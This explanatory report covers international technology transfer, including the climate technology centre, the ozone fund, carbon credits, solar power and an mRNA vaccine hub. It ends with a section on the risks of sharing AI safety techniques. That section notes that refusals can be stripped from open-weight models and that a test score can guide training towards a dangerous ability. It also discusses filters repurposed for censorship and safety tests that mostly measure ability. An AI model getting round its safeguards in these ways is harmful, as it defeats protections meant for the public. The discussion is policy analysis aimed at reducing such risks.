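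EY's finding on value for money is hard to assess. EY could see that the centre produced a lot of reports, training and policy advice with a small staff, but whether this was a good use of $50 million depends on what the advice achieved, which nobody measured. EY implied as much in its first recommendation, which was to make follow-up evaluation a permanent service.

Donors are more critical of how the centre chooses its work. Some funding agencies told EY that the centre's scope was still too broad and its direction unclear, even after it had narrowed its programme to five areas such as energy systems and transport. Donors also want clearer evidence of results before they give more money, although they acknowledged that the centre's reporting had improved. The centre says it needs more money to collect that evidence.

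Some recipients want a broader programme. They said the "top-down" choice of five areas made it harder to get help with what their countries needed. Several national offices also thought the assistance was too soft and asked for demonstration projects, and one suggestion was that rich countries should transfer technology at little or no cost. Donors and recipients thus agree that the centre should produce something more visible than another plan, but they disagree about who should decide what it works on. Advisory Board members from developing countries told EY that they wanted more say on the Board too.

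The CTCN is tiny compared with the technology transfer promised in Article 4.5. But the convention places that duty on developed countries, and a technical centre can't fulfil it for them by running better workshops. Critics who blame the centre for a lack of transfer are partly blaming it for the small budget and limited powers that governments gave it. It is fairer to criticise the slow procurement, the unspent balance and the missing follow-up, since the centre and its host could have done more about those.

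### The contest to host the centre

The CTCN needs a host organisation to employ its staff, handle its money and sign its contracts. A group of institutions under UNEP ranked first in the original selection, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the discussions on key elements of the potential host agreement* (2012). UNEP ran the centre jointly with UNIDO until 2023, when UNEP became the sole host. People EY interviewed thought the change had made it clearer who was in charge, but found that fundraising and project approval had slowed. The centre also lost some of UNIDO's technical specialists.

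At the Belém summit, governments extended the centre's term to the end of 2041 and opened a competition to host it. The winner would host for five years, with two possible five-year renewals. The centre's revised functions, which apply from 2027, include supporting pilot and demonstration projects and evaluating the long-term effects of its assistance. On paper, these functions address much of what its critics had asked for.

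Twenty-two organisations applied, but only six supplied all the required information. A panel of ten people, six from the CTCN's Advisory Board and four from the TEC, judged these bids against 19 criteria in four groups. Each member marked each criterion as met or not met. In the table, "fully met" means that all of the marks were passes, "met" means 80–99% were, "partially met" 50–79%, and "not met" less than half. UNOPS is the UN Office for Project Services, which manages procurement and projects for other agencies.

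| Bidder | Governance | Technical ability | Financial management | Plan for the CTCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | Met | Fully met | Met | Fully met |
| UNIDO with UNOPS | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| African Centre for Technology Studies | Partially met | Met | Met | Met |
| Confederation of Indian Industry | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Nalanda University | Not met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |
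| Consortium of Egypt the Dream Foundation | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partially met |

The panel shortlisted the first two. The gap between them may have been large or very small, because a bid that passed 99% of the time and one that passed 80% of the time both count as "met". The African Centre for Technology Studies missed the shortlist only because it fell short on governance.

UNIDO and UNOPS designed their bid to reduce the delays. They proposed ready-made packages for common requests, an online system for tracking requests, and quick advice for urgent cases, with UNIDO in charge of technical work and UNOPS in charge of contracts. The UNFCCC panel liked these features but saw limited evidence that the two agencies had achieved such speed in comparable work. UNEP could cite systems that already handled about 130 assistances at various stages. Any challenger would have found this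 advantage hard to match, because only UNEP and its former partner had ever run the centre.

The independent review played little part in the selection. In April 2026, EY presented interim findings to the Advisory Board in slides titled *Third independent review of the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN)* (2026). The slides describe the centre as "only partially efficient" and list slow UNEP procurement as one cause. But the panel's rules required members to judge each criterion solely on the bidders' written proposals. EY's final report came out in August, two months after governments made their recommendation.

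That recommendation came in June from the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a standing committee of the climate convention. UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026) records that the committee recommended UNEP and encouraged it to seek partnerships with UNIDO and UNOPS. This looks like a compromise in which UNEP would keep the centre but be encouraged to bring back UNIDO, its partner until 2023, and to use UNOPS's procurement skills. UNEP can decide how far to go, since the partnerships are not required. The committee asked officials to draft an agreement with UNEP in time for November and left the final decision to COP31 in Antalya.

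Governments at the summit failed to agree on its main text, the "Antalya pact", after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Carbon Brief also reported a 70% fall in climate-finance pledges, which is bad for the technology centre because it relies on voluntary contributions. Governments adopted many separate items in the closing session, but Carbon Brief's opening summary doesn't mention the centre among them, so it is too early to treat UNEP as the confirmed host rather than the recommended one.

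## Which technology-transfer schemes did move technology, and why?

Developing countries replaced nearly all their ozone-destroying chemicals within a few decades, helped by a treaty fund that paid factories to convert. Solar power also spread worldwide, mostly through trade and national industrial policy. Carbon credits and a vaccine programme based in South Africa have had more mixed results.

| Case | Who paid | What recipients had to do | Who held the know-how | Measure of success |
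|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund for ozone protection, since 1991 | Richer countries | Cut listed chemicals by fixed dates | Mostly chemical and equipment companies in rich countries | Tonnes of chemicals phased out |
| Clean Development Mechanism, from the early 2000s | Buyers of carbon credits | Keep emissions below an agreed baseline | Equipment suppliers, foreign or local | Tonnes of emissions avoided |
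| Solar manufacturing in China, from about 2000 | Investors, Chinese public bodies, and foreign electricity customers | Nothing under any UN scheme | At first, foreign equipment makers and researchers | Sales and prices |
| mRNA vaccine programme, since 2021 | Mainly European governments, the EU, Canada and South Africa | Share inventions, and limit prices in a declared emergency | Companies that refused to help, and public scientists who agreed to | Partners able to make vaccines |

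### Paying factories to change their chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund according to the UN's scale of contributions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the Fund to meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists costs that count, including new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, and losses from closing a plant early.

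Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new equipment, a $100,000 licence and $50,000 of retraining, and the new process will save it $150,000. After subtracting the savings, its incremental cost is $900,000. The Fund generally doesn't pay for the share of a factory owned by a company from a rich country. If such a company owned a third of this factory, the grant would be $600,000, and the local owner would be no poorer for converting.

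The owner also has a deadline. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010. The delay gave suppliers time to fix problems with the substitutes and reduce their prices before poorer countries had to buy them. The deadlines for later chemicals are staggered in the same way. Developing countries must cut HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, by 97.5% by 2030. They must also reduce HFCs, later substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Most must cut HFCs by 10% by 2029, while India and nine other countries have until 2032.

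Trade measures encouraged countries to join the treaty. Article 4 bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and restricts trade in products that contain them. A country outside the treaty would have lost suppliers and export markets and received no money from the Fund. Every UN member state eventually joined, though it is hard to separate the effect of the trade measures from that of the money.

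The Fund attaches conditions to its grants. The *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), describes several of them. A government that wants money to finish phasing out HCFCs has to describe the laws that will keep HCFC use within the limits after 2030. For work on servicing refrigerators, the Fund holds back the last 10% of the money until the final year of the plan.

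Donors can't set these conditions alone, because developing and developed countries have balanced representation on the Fund's Executive Committee. If the treaty's members can't reach consensus on the Fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most voting members from each group. Recipients are therefore in a much stronger position than the national offices that complained about the CTCN's choice of priorities.

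### What the ozone money achieved

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that between 1991 and 2025 governments pledged $5.1 billion to the Fund, which paid out $3.9 billion. The payments average more than $110 million a year, compared with about $10 million a year for the CTCN. By June 2026 the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86% of them. The money pays for factory conversions, national ozone offices, and training for technicians and customs officers.

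The projects phased out about 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. That total seems to combine production and consumption, so it may count some chemicals twice. The cost was roughly $7,600 a tonne, or somewhat less excluding spending on HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

The Fund's figures for its climate benefits are harder to use. It reports avoiding 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 1991–2021 in one place and 51.1 billion tonnes for 1995–2021 in another. The smaller number may be a yearly rate, since 23 years at that rate would give roughly the larger one. The Fund's cost estimate of $0.07 per tonne depends on the larger number, and using the smaller one would raise it to nearly $1.80.

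Not all of this success is due to the Fund. As rich countries stopped buying CFC equipment, suppliers everywhere had reason to change their products, and some factories in developing countries would have converted without a grant. The substitutes were also close enough to the old chemicals that a refrigerator factory could keep making refrigerators.

But the measure of success is much better than a count of workshops, because independent scientists can check what governments report against measurements of the chemicals in the air. The campaign group EIA (2025) points out that unexpected emissions of CFC-11 came to light in 2018, years after the phase-out was supposed to be complete. There is still an unexplained gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22.

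At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments asked for more research on that gap but couldn't agree on new monitoring stations or stronger measures against illegal trade. They agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029. In their latest estimate, the treaty's experts put the need at about twice that, $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Only $360 million of the agreed sum is new money, less than in any three-year period since the Fund's first, even before allowing for inflation. The other $335 million is left over from earlier years.

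The shortage may be less severe than it looks, because the experts' estimates depend heavily on when countries spend the money. Moving some HFC spending to later years lowered the 2027–2029 total by about $270 million. The HFC cuts are going fairly well so far. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and that almost all members met their first targets.

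### Carbon credits and the transfer they didn't pay for

The Clean Development Mechanism was a market scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. A government or company in a rich country could pay for a project in a developing country and receive credits for the avoided emissions, which counted towards its own target. The credits equalled the emissions expected without the project minus the emissions with it.

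For example, a 50-megawatt wind farm might produce 110,000 megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour replaced electricity that would have caused 0.9 tonnes of emissions, the farm would earn 99,000 credits a year. At €10 each, the credits would bring in nearly €1 million. After prices fell below €1 in 2012, they would have brought in less than €100,000. The payment was the same whether the developer trained local engineers or flew in a foreign crew for every repair.

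Transfer was therefore a side effect, and researchers have tried to measure how often it happened. In a 2008 study, Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière examined the 644 projects registered by May 2007. They found transfer in 43% of the projects, which accounted for 84% of the expected emission reductions. Much of the gap between those two figures came from a few very large projects that destroyed industrial gases such as HFC-23. Transfer was more common in projects that belonged to subsidiaries of rich-country companies.

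The researchers counted a project if its design document described importing equipment, knowledge or both. Murphy, Kirkman, Seres and Haites updated this research in 2015 with a far larger set of projects, also using design documents.

These claims are weak evidence of transfer, because developers wrote the documents to get their projects approved, usually before building anything. They had to show that a project needed the income from credits, and a technology new to the country helped make that case. Approval didn't require proof that local staff later learned to maintain or copy the equipment. If a fifth of the claims in the 2008 study were wrong, and no developer had left out a real transfer, the transfer rate would fall from 43% to 34%.

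The test also gives odd results when transfer succeeds. Once Chinese companies had learned to build good wind turbines, a new Chinese wind farm could buy turbines locally and be counted as a project without transfer. A falling rate of transfer could therefore mean either that foreign companies were sharing less or that local companies had less left to learn.

SDG Action's *Is clean technology transfer an empty promise?* reports that most of the scheme's funding went to attractive markets such as China and only about 5% to African countries. Buyers wanted the cheapest credits, and a large project in an industrial country could supply more of them for the same paperwork. The article adds that projects meant to transfer technology more often just installed it. The scheme probably reduced the cost of some emission cuts, but it gave buyers no reason to go where skills were scarcest.

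### How solar power spread

The price of solar panels, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to under 40 cents in 2019. As a rule of thumb, it dropped by about 20% each time the total capacity installed worldwide doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89%. A country that subsidised solar power at home therefore also made panels cheaper for everyone else.

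In 2000, Germany began a large scheme that guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for 20 years, and electricity customers paid for it through their bills. Other European countries had similar schemes. Chinese solar manufacturers sold most of their early output to these markets, so European customers paid for much of the growth of China's industry without any transfer agreement.

De la Tour, Glachant and Ménière (2011) found that Chinese solar companies got their know-how mostly by buying production equipment on a competitive international market and recruiting skilled executives from the Chinese diaspora. A company that sells a production line has a strong incentive to make sure it works, and usually sends engineers to set it up. The executives brought tacit knowledge that didn't come with the equipment.

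Chinese public policy then helped the industry grow. Local governments and state banks offered land and cheap loans, and from 2011 a nationally guaranteed price for solar power created a large market at home. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in new solar manufacturing capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe. By then China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of production.

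SDG Action credits China's success in clean technology partly to joint ventures and local content rules, which make foreign companies use local suppliers. These methods probably matter more for cars than for solar panels, given how the solar companies got their machines and staff. The article notes that other countries tried local content rules but struggled to repeat China's success. Most of them had smaller home markets and less industrial capacity.

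Solar power reached most countries as a finished product. A farmer in Kenya can buy a cheap Chinese panel and have a local electrician install it, although nobody in Kenya has learned to make solar cells. This is diffusion with very little transfer. It is enough to provide cheap, clean electricity but not to build a local industry.

The original leaders also lost business. Many German solar manufacturers went bankrupt as Chinese competitors expanded, and the United States and the EU responded with tariffs. A company that saw this would have good reason to be careful about sharing its know-how, even if cheaper panels benefited the world as a whole.

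### A vaccine made without the original makers

In June 2021, after rich countries had bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Medicines Patent Pool, a body that negotiates licences for medicines, launched an mRNA technology transfer programme. They chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop a vaccine and teach manufacturers in other developing countries to make it. Herder and Benavides (2024), in *'Our project, your problem?'*, reconstruct what happened from contracts, government records and interviews with 35 people.

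WHO took the idea of a central hub from an earlier influenza vaccine programme. A WHO official recalled that retired experts had got very tired travelling from factory to factory to teach the same process. With a hub, the trainees would come to the teachers. But Afrigen's original budget assumed that an established company would teach Afrigen first. Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac weren't interested in doing so.

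Afrigen made its own version within six months, working largely from a Moderna "recipe" published online, according to *WHO's mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces 'Uncertainty and Structural Weaknesses'* (Cullinan, 2024). Scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand used public information to design the DNA template for the vaccine. A US government laboratory later trained Afrigen's staff. A Canadian company sold Afrigen a machine that wraps the mRNA in tiny fat particles, along with a ready-made mixture of the fats. Afrigen then chose a different machine for larger-scale production because it was simpler and cheaper to run, which would suit the partners.

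Afrigen did without the original makers' know-how. Public laboratories replaced part of it, and equipment sellers supplied some of the rest, much as they had for China's solar companies. But because the original makers refused to help, Afrigen had to develop a product from scratch when people needed vaccines immediately.

By early 2024, donors had committed $117 million and paid $89 million. The programme allocated 73% to the South African group and 27% to the 14 partners elsewhere. If divided equally, the partners' share would be about $2.3 million each, a small part of the cost of a vaccine factory. Some donors also restricted how their money could be used. Canada limited its contribution to five countries, and Germany funded a post at Afrigen that stayed empty because only German or French citizens could fill it.

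Partners that sign the programme's agreement get a free licence to use the technology in developing countries, and in return must license their own inventions to the Medicines Patent Pool. They must limit prices to 20% above production cost only for products aimed at a declared international health emergency, and none of the diseases partners were targeting at the time of the study qualified. The Medicines Patent Pool's director told Herder and Benavides that its model relies on competition, with potentially 15 companies receiving the technology. Herder and Benavides think this leaves too much to the market.

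Progress reports are a little hard to compare. In *From vision to reality*, the Medicines Patent Pool expected just over a quarter of the partners to have received Afrigen's full technology platform by the end of 2024, and the rest during 2025. In June 2025 it announced that all 15 partners had received "foundational" mRNA technology, which may mean something less than the full platform (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025).

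In May 2026, South Africa's regulator certified Afrigen's factory to make products for early clinical trials. *'Failure was Never an Option'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that it was the first African facility with this certification. Partners are working on products for diseases from dengue to cancer, but any product from Afrigen's factory would still have to go through trials and win approval before going on sale.

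The larger problem is finding customers. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines has shrunk, and the new manufacturers' products will probably cost more than those of the large companies that already supply the world. Funders also turned down Afrigen's proposals for vaccines against Lassa fever and RSV, a common lung infection. The organisers expected the programme to pay for itself by 2026, but have since planned a second phase that runs to 2030. Some companies in the earlier influenza programme stopped production. The same WHO official would consider the mRNA programme a success if a handful of its partners managed to make vaccines.

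### Patents or know-how?

Developing countries have argued for decades that patents let foreign companies refuse to share technology or charge too much for it. *Technology Transfer to Support Just Transitions Towards Sustainable Development in Developing Countries* (Yu, 2024) proposes voluntary patent pools, a new international fund and fuller use of the exceptions in world trade rules. *Technology Transfer and Climate Change* (Perrone, 2022) warns that international rules may stop poorer countries from using policies that helped Japan and South Korea catch up. Of the regional trade agreements signed between 2010 and 2018, 58% prohibit governments from requiring technology transfer.

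The United States, the EU and most other rich countries reply that companies invent more when they can profit from their inventions, and sell them abroad more readily when local competitors can't copy them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds that forced transfer often brings outdated technology. SDG Action argues that China's success contradicts the case for strong patents. But that success is weak evidence about patents in solar power, because the basic patents on silicon cells had expired long before and equipment makers were eager to sell.

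The ozone treaty is a better test. According to an opinion piece in The Hindu, India wanted the treaty to make technology transfer mandatory. But under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A*, members only have to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals on fair terms. This is about as vague as the promise in the climate convention, so the wording of the transfer clause can't explain why the ozone treaty did better.

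Critics and defenders of the Fund disagree about whether it pays for patents. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* complained that the Fund didn't cover the high cost of patented technology, and that foreign companies quoted an Indian firm an absurd price. Seidel and Ye (2016), in *Ten Myths About Intellectual Property Rights and the Montreal Protocol*, answer that patents and royalties are on the list of eligible costs and that the Fund's guidelines for several industries included them. They are right about the rules, but eligibility does little for a factory if the patent's owner won't sell or asks for more than the Fund's reviewers will approve.

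The same argument has returned over HFO-1234yf, a newer refrigerant for car air conditioners. Seidel and Ye found that India had granted only 12 of the 116 patent applications they reviewed, compared with a third in the United States. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Resolving the IPR Issue during HFC Phase-down* (2016) found that India had granted many patents on making and using the chemical. How broad each patent is may matter more than how many there are. According to Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other*, a patent that India granted to Honeywell in 2012 covers the use of a range of such chemicals in car air conditioning. An Indian company that invented its own way to make one still couldn't sell it for that purpose.

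Later deadlines for developing countries can solve part of the problem. CEEW, a research organisation in Delhi, argues that patents have often expired by the time these countries have to switch. Indian patents last 20 years from filing, so the Honeywell patent will expire by 2032 at the latest, the year of India's first required cut in HFCs. But companies may hold later patents on improved mixtures, and even CEEW calls patents on uses a growing concern. The delay was too short for HFC-134a, an earlier substitute whose patents outlasted the 2010 deadline for CFCs.

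A lack of know-how caused trouble for the vaccine programme before patents did. Afrigen could make its vaccine in the laboratory without a licence from the original makers, but it had to work out steps that Moderna's engineers could have explained. In June 2022, members of the World Trade Organization relaxed patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines, but the decision didn't oblige any company to teach its methods. Patents could become a bigger obstacle once the partners have something to sell. Companies have been filing more patents in South Africa and other developing countries on uses of mRNA, and these could block some of the partners' products.

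Both sides are therefore partly right. A broad patent can keep a capable company out of a market. This is why the issue matters so much to India, which has a strong chemical industry. Removing the patent helps a company much less if it doesn't yet have engineers who can use the invention.

### What the successes had in common

In the two clear successes, the people who had to adopt the technology could expect to gain from it. The owner of a refrigerator factory got a grant and avoided breaking the law. A solar manufacturer in China could sell its panels to customers in Germany. Both also had a reason to keep using the technology after the initial help ended, whereas vaccine manufacturers still have to find buyers.

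The holders of the know-how also had a reason to share it. Chemical and equipment companies could sell substitutes to converted factories, and makers of solar production lines competed for Chinese orders. Pfizer and Moderna, by contrast, had little to gain from training future competitors. Funding the recipient doesn't remove this obstacle unless some of the money goes to the owner of the know-how or pays for another source, as it did at Afrigen.

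Paying for a measurable result helps only if that result is what the funder wants. The Multilateral Fund and the Clean Development Mechanism both paid for measurable reductions. The Fund's projects had to put substitutes into factories, so a tonne phased out usually meant that a factory had changed its technology. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, however, project developers could earn carbon credits with equipment that local engineers never learned to repair.

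The importance of binding obligations is harder to judge. They seem to have been important for ozone, because without a deadline many factories could have put off converting. But no treaty made China produce solar panels, so obligations aren't always necessary. A large and reliable market may have the same effect.

Four cases can't establish a general rule. Four conditions (money for recipients, a lasting reason to use the technology, willing suppliers and a good measure), each either present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the cases cover four at most. The conditions also tend to occur together, so nobody can tell how the ozone fund would have done without trade measures, or with a tenth of the money. The cases are evidence against two simpler ideas, that money is enough and that no technology moves without the original owner's consent.

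These cases are also a favourable sample because the spread of refrigerants, solar panels and vaccines worried competitors much more than security officials. Governments that offered nuclear assistance, by contrast, had to consider what else the recipient might use it for.

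## Can sharing safety techniques increase danger?

Sharing most safety techniques adds little danger, because anyone can already download them. The exceptions are detailed tests of weapons knowledge and hands-on help for organisations that would use filters or alignment methods against other people.

Critics of sharing safety techniques have four worries. Tests for dangerous abilities may spread hazardous knowledge, and alignment methods may make models more capable. Censors and criminals can use the same filters and training methods as everyone else, and safety tools may encourage developers to take bigger risks.

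### Hazardous knowledge in tests

A test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon has to resemble the real task. It shows an attacker what to study, and it may include an answer key that explains how to get past the difficult steps. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests on weapons and cyberattacks can involve a lot of specialist knowledge, which could leak to whoever helps run them.

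They also describe two less obvious dangers. The first is that elicitation techniques, the prompting methods testers use to find out the most a model can do, can also improve a product. For example, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. The second is that anyone trying to create a harmful ability can use a numerical score for that ability to measure their progress.

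Researchers can reduce the first danger by testing models on knowledge closely related to the dangerous facts instead of the facts themselves. Li and colleagues did this in 2024 with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They removed sensitive material before releasing the questions. This approach measures dangerous knowledge less directly, since a model can know the related facts but lack the crucial ones.

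An institute can also keep its questions secret, run the test itself and tell the developer only the result. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private. A developer who could submit a model repeatedly might still use the scores to train towards the dangerous ability, so the institute would have to limit the number of attempts, or report only whether the model is above or below a level of concern. The danger comes from the number of people who hold the questions, and a clinic in Nairobi doesn't need to hold them, because whether the model is above or below that level is nearly all it needs to know.

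### Alignment methods and ability

Alignment methods make models more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model probably knew far less, but it was better at doing what users asked. A laboratory that teaches this method to a competitor helps the competitor sell its product.

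It is harder to say how closely safety in general is related to ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this by giving 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one ability score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the same models on safety tests and compared that ranking with the ranking by ability. A correlation of 100% means both rankings put the models in the same order, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

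| What a good score means | Test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| People or AI judges like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| The model avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| The model shows few American stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| The model resists jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
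| The model doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| The model lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, a safety test like TruthfulQA mostly measures ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that this is true of around half the safety tests they examined. They call it safetywashing when a developer presents a gain in ability as progress on safety.

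The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject being measured. Calibration, for instance, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. An organisation that gives small developers the Brier score as a safety test would be giving them an ability test they probably already have.

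These figures compare different models, so they don't show what happens when a developer applies a safety technique to one model. With 26 models, a correlation of 28.5% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −13% to 61%, and the uncertainty is larger still because many of the models belong to the same families. The group helped build several of the tests that came out as distinct from ability, including WMDP, although it also helped build ETHICS, which did not. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

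Later results suggest that safer models are not always more capable, and that the relationship depends on what a test demands. In the joint tests of AI agents that Seah and colleagues reported, larger versions of the same models were generally safer, but the agents needed competence as well as restraint to pass. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found in *Safety Tax* (2025) that safety training made reasoning models refuse more harmful requests but also made them worse at reasoning. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data removed dangerous knowledge without any loss of unrelated abilities.

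The worry that sharing safety techniques will make models more capable therefore applies mainly to methods that teach models to follow instructions and please users. Small developers already have commercial reasons to use these methods, and the recipes have been public for years, so a transfer programme would hardly speed up their spread. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem to come with greater ability, and customers rarely pay for it. Outside help would therefore make more difference to jailbreak resistance, and would do little to make models more powerful.

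If general ability predicts hazardous knowledge as well as the WMDP result suggests, a small developer can roughly estimate a model's danger from ordinary public tests. But the estimate fails for models trained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Filters in the wrong hands

A filter blocks whatever its operator sets it to block. An operator of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, can replace a rule against bomb-making with a rule against criticising the president. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard already has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. What that category covers in practice depends on who decides what is false.

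China tests AI models for safety and censorship in a single procedure. A 2024 document from its cybersecurity standards committee asks providers to test their models against a list of risks that includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to subvert state power. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. An engineer who learns how to make a model refuse requests that breach privacy can use the same methods to make it refuse requests that express political dissent.

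Filters also make mass screening very cheap. Suppose a government wants to check 10 million messages a day, each 200 tokens long. Paying people $10 an hour to do this, at 30 seconds a message, would cost about $830,000 a day. A filter with 0.8 billion parameters would need about seven hours on a single A100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. Renting the chip would cost roughly $12 at a typical price of $1.50 to $2 an hour, which is well below the price in the Nairobi example. Real systems have other overheads, but a state could easily afford even ten times that amount.

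Withholding filters would do little about this now, since a ministry can already download several good ones. But a team of foreign engineers who spent three months adjusting a filter for an interior ministry could make the filter considerably more effective, and the ministry couldn't get that help from a download. It therefore makes sense to check who receives technical assistance and what for. This will sometimes be hard, because the same ministry may be responsible for child protection and for silencing journalists.

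Alignment methods raise a similar problem, because a reliable assistant would help a fraud gang as much as it would help a bank. But most criminals do not need to train a model themselves, because they can take an open-weight model that already follows instructions and remove its refusals.

### Safer products and bolder use

Developers may use a safety technique as a reason to take more risk. Suppose a clinic's health chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, or 10 in total. A filter that catches 60% of them leaves four. If the clinic then lets the chatbot answer two and a half times as many questions, with the same share of dangerous answers before filtering, 10 a month will again reach patients. Patients will also get 15,000 more answers a month, most of them presumably helpful, so the filter could still be worthwhile even if total harm rose.

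The best-known evidence on this effect comes from car safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safety rules by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Later research has found a weaker effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), for example, found that seat belts saved lives, with no significant sign that people who wore them drove less carefully. But AI companies may respond to safety improvements by taking more additional risk than drivers do, because they can pass much of the harm on to others, while a driver who wears a seat belt still fears a crash.

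Leading laboratories openly link safeguards to release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters to block help with weapons because it couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough to need them. Under the company's policy, a model that needed such protections couldn't go on sale without them, so in this sense the filters made the release possible, as they were meant to.

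*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* takes the worry much further, arguing that if some failure is inevitable and safety measures allow a system to become more powerful before it fails, those measures make the eventual failure worse. The argument depends on the assumption that failure is inevitable, and it has little force for less-resourced developers. A filter doesn't make a clinic's chatbot more powerful, because the chatbot's power depends on the underlying model and the budget.

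False confidence is a more realistic danger for them. A developer may expand a service because of a good score on a supposed safety test that measures something else. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used one half of a bias test as a measure of safety, although the test's makers had included that half only as a comparison and scores on it mostly tracked ability. A team of four could make the same mistake as a well-staffed laboratory, so anyone who distributes a test should explain what a good score doesn't show.

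### What could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues ask what geopolitical rivals such as the United States and China could safely work on together. They use four criteria: whether the work would advance the most powerful AI systems anywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area of work | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
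|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident reports | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much computing a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and test software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

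They judge protocols and verification to be the easier areas, without ruling out the other two. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows, although countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Verification checks a claim someone has already made, so it needn't reveal anything new. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival who helped design the checks might hide a way to cheat in them. Developing the software in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, would make that harder.

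The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and the paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of each area. Its categories are also broad. Infrastructure includes both a shared computing cluster, which somebody could use to build a dangerous model, and test programs such as Inspect and Moonshot, which Bucknall and colleagues think probably expose no secrets. Evaluations also vary widely, from tests for bias in Swahili to tests of hacking ability. Anyone deciding what to share therefore has to look at the particular test, dataset or program.

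Most small developers aren't strategic rivals of the United States or China. A laboratory has little reason to fear that a clinic's appointment assistant will overtake its own models, so the risk of helping the recipient catch up matters much less. Sharing could still expose secrets, because a small developer may have weak security and a more dangerous party could steal them.

### Did civilian nuclear help spread weapons?

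Nuclear diplomacy is the longest record of sharing a technology while trying to prevent one of its uses. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for electricity, medicine and research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Diplomats call these inspections "safeguards", a term that in AI can refer to filters.

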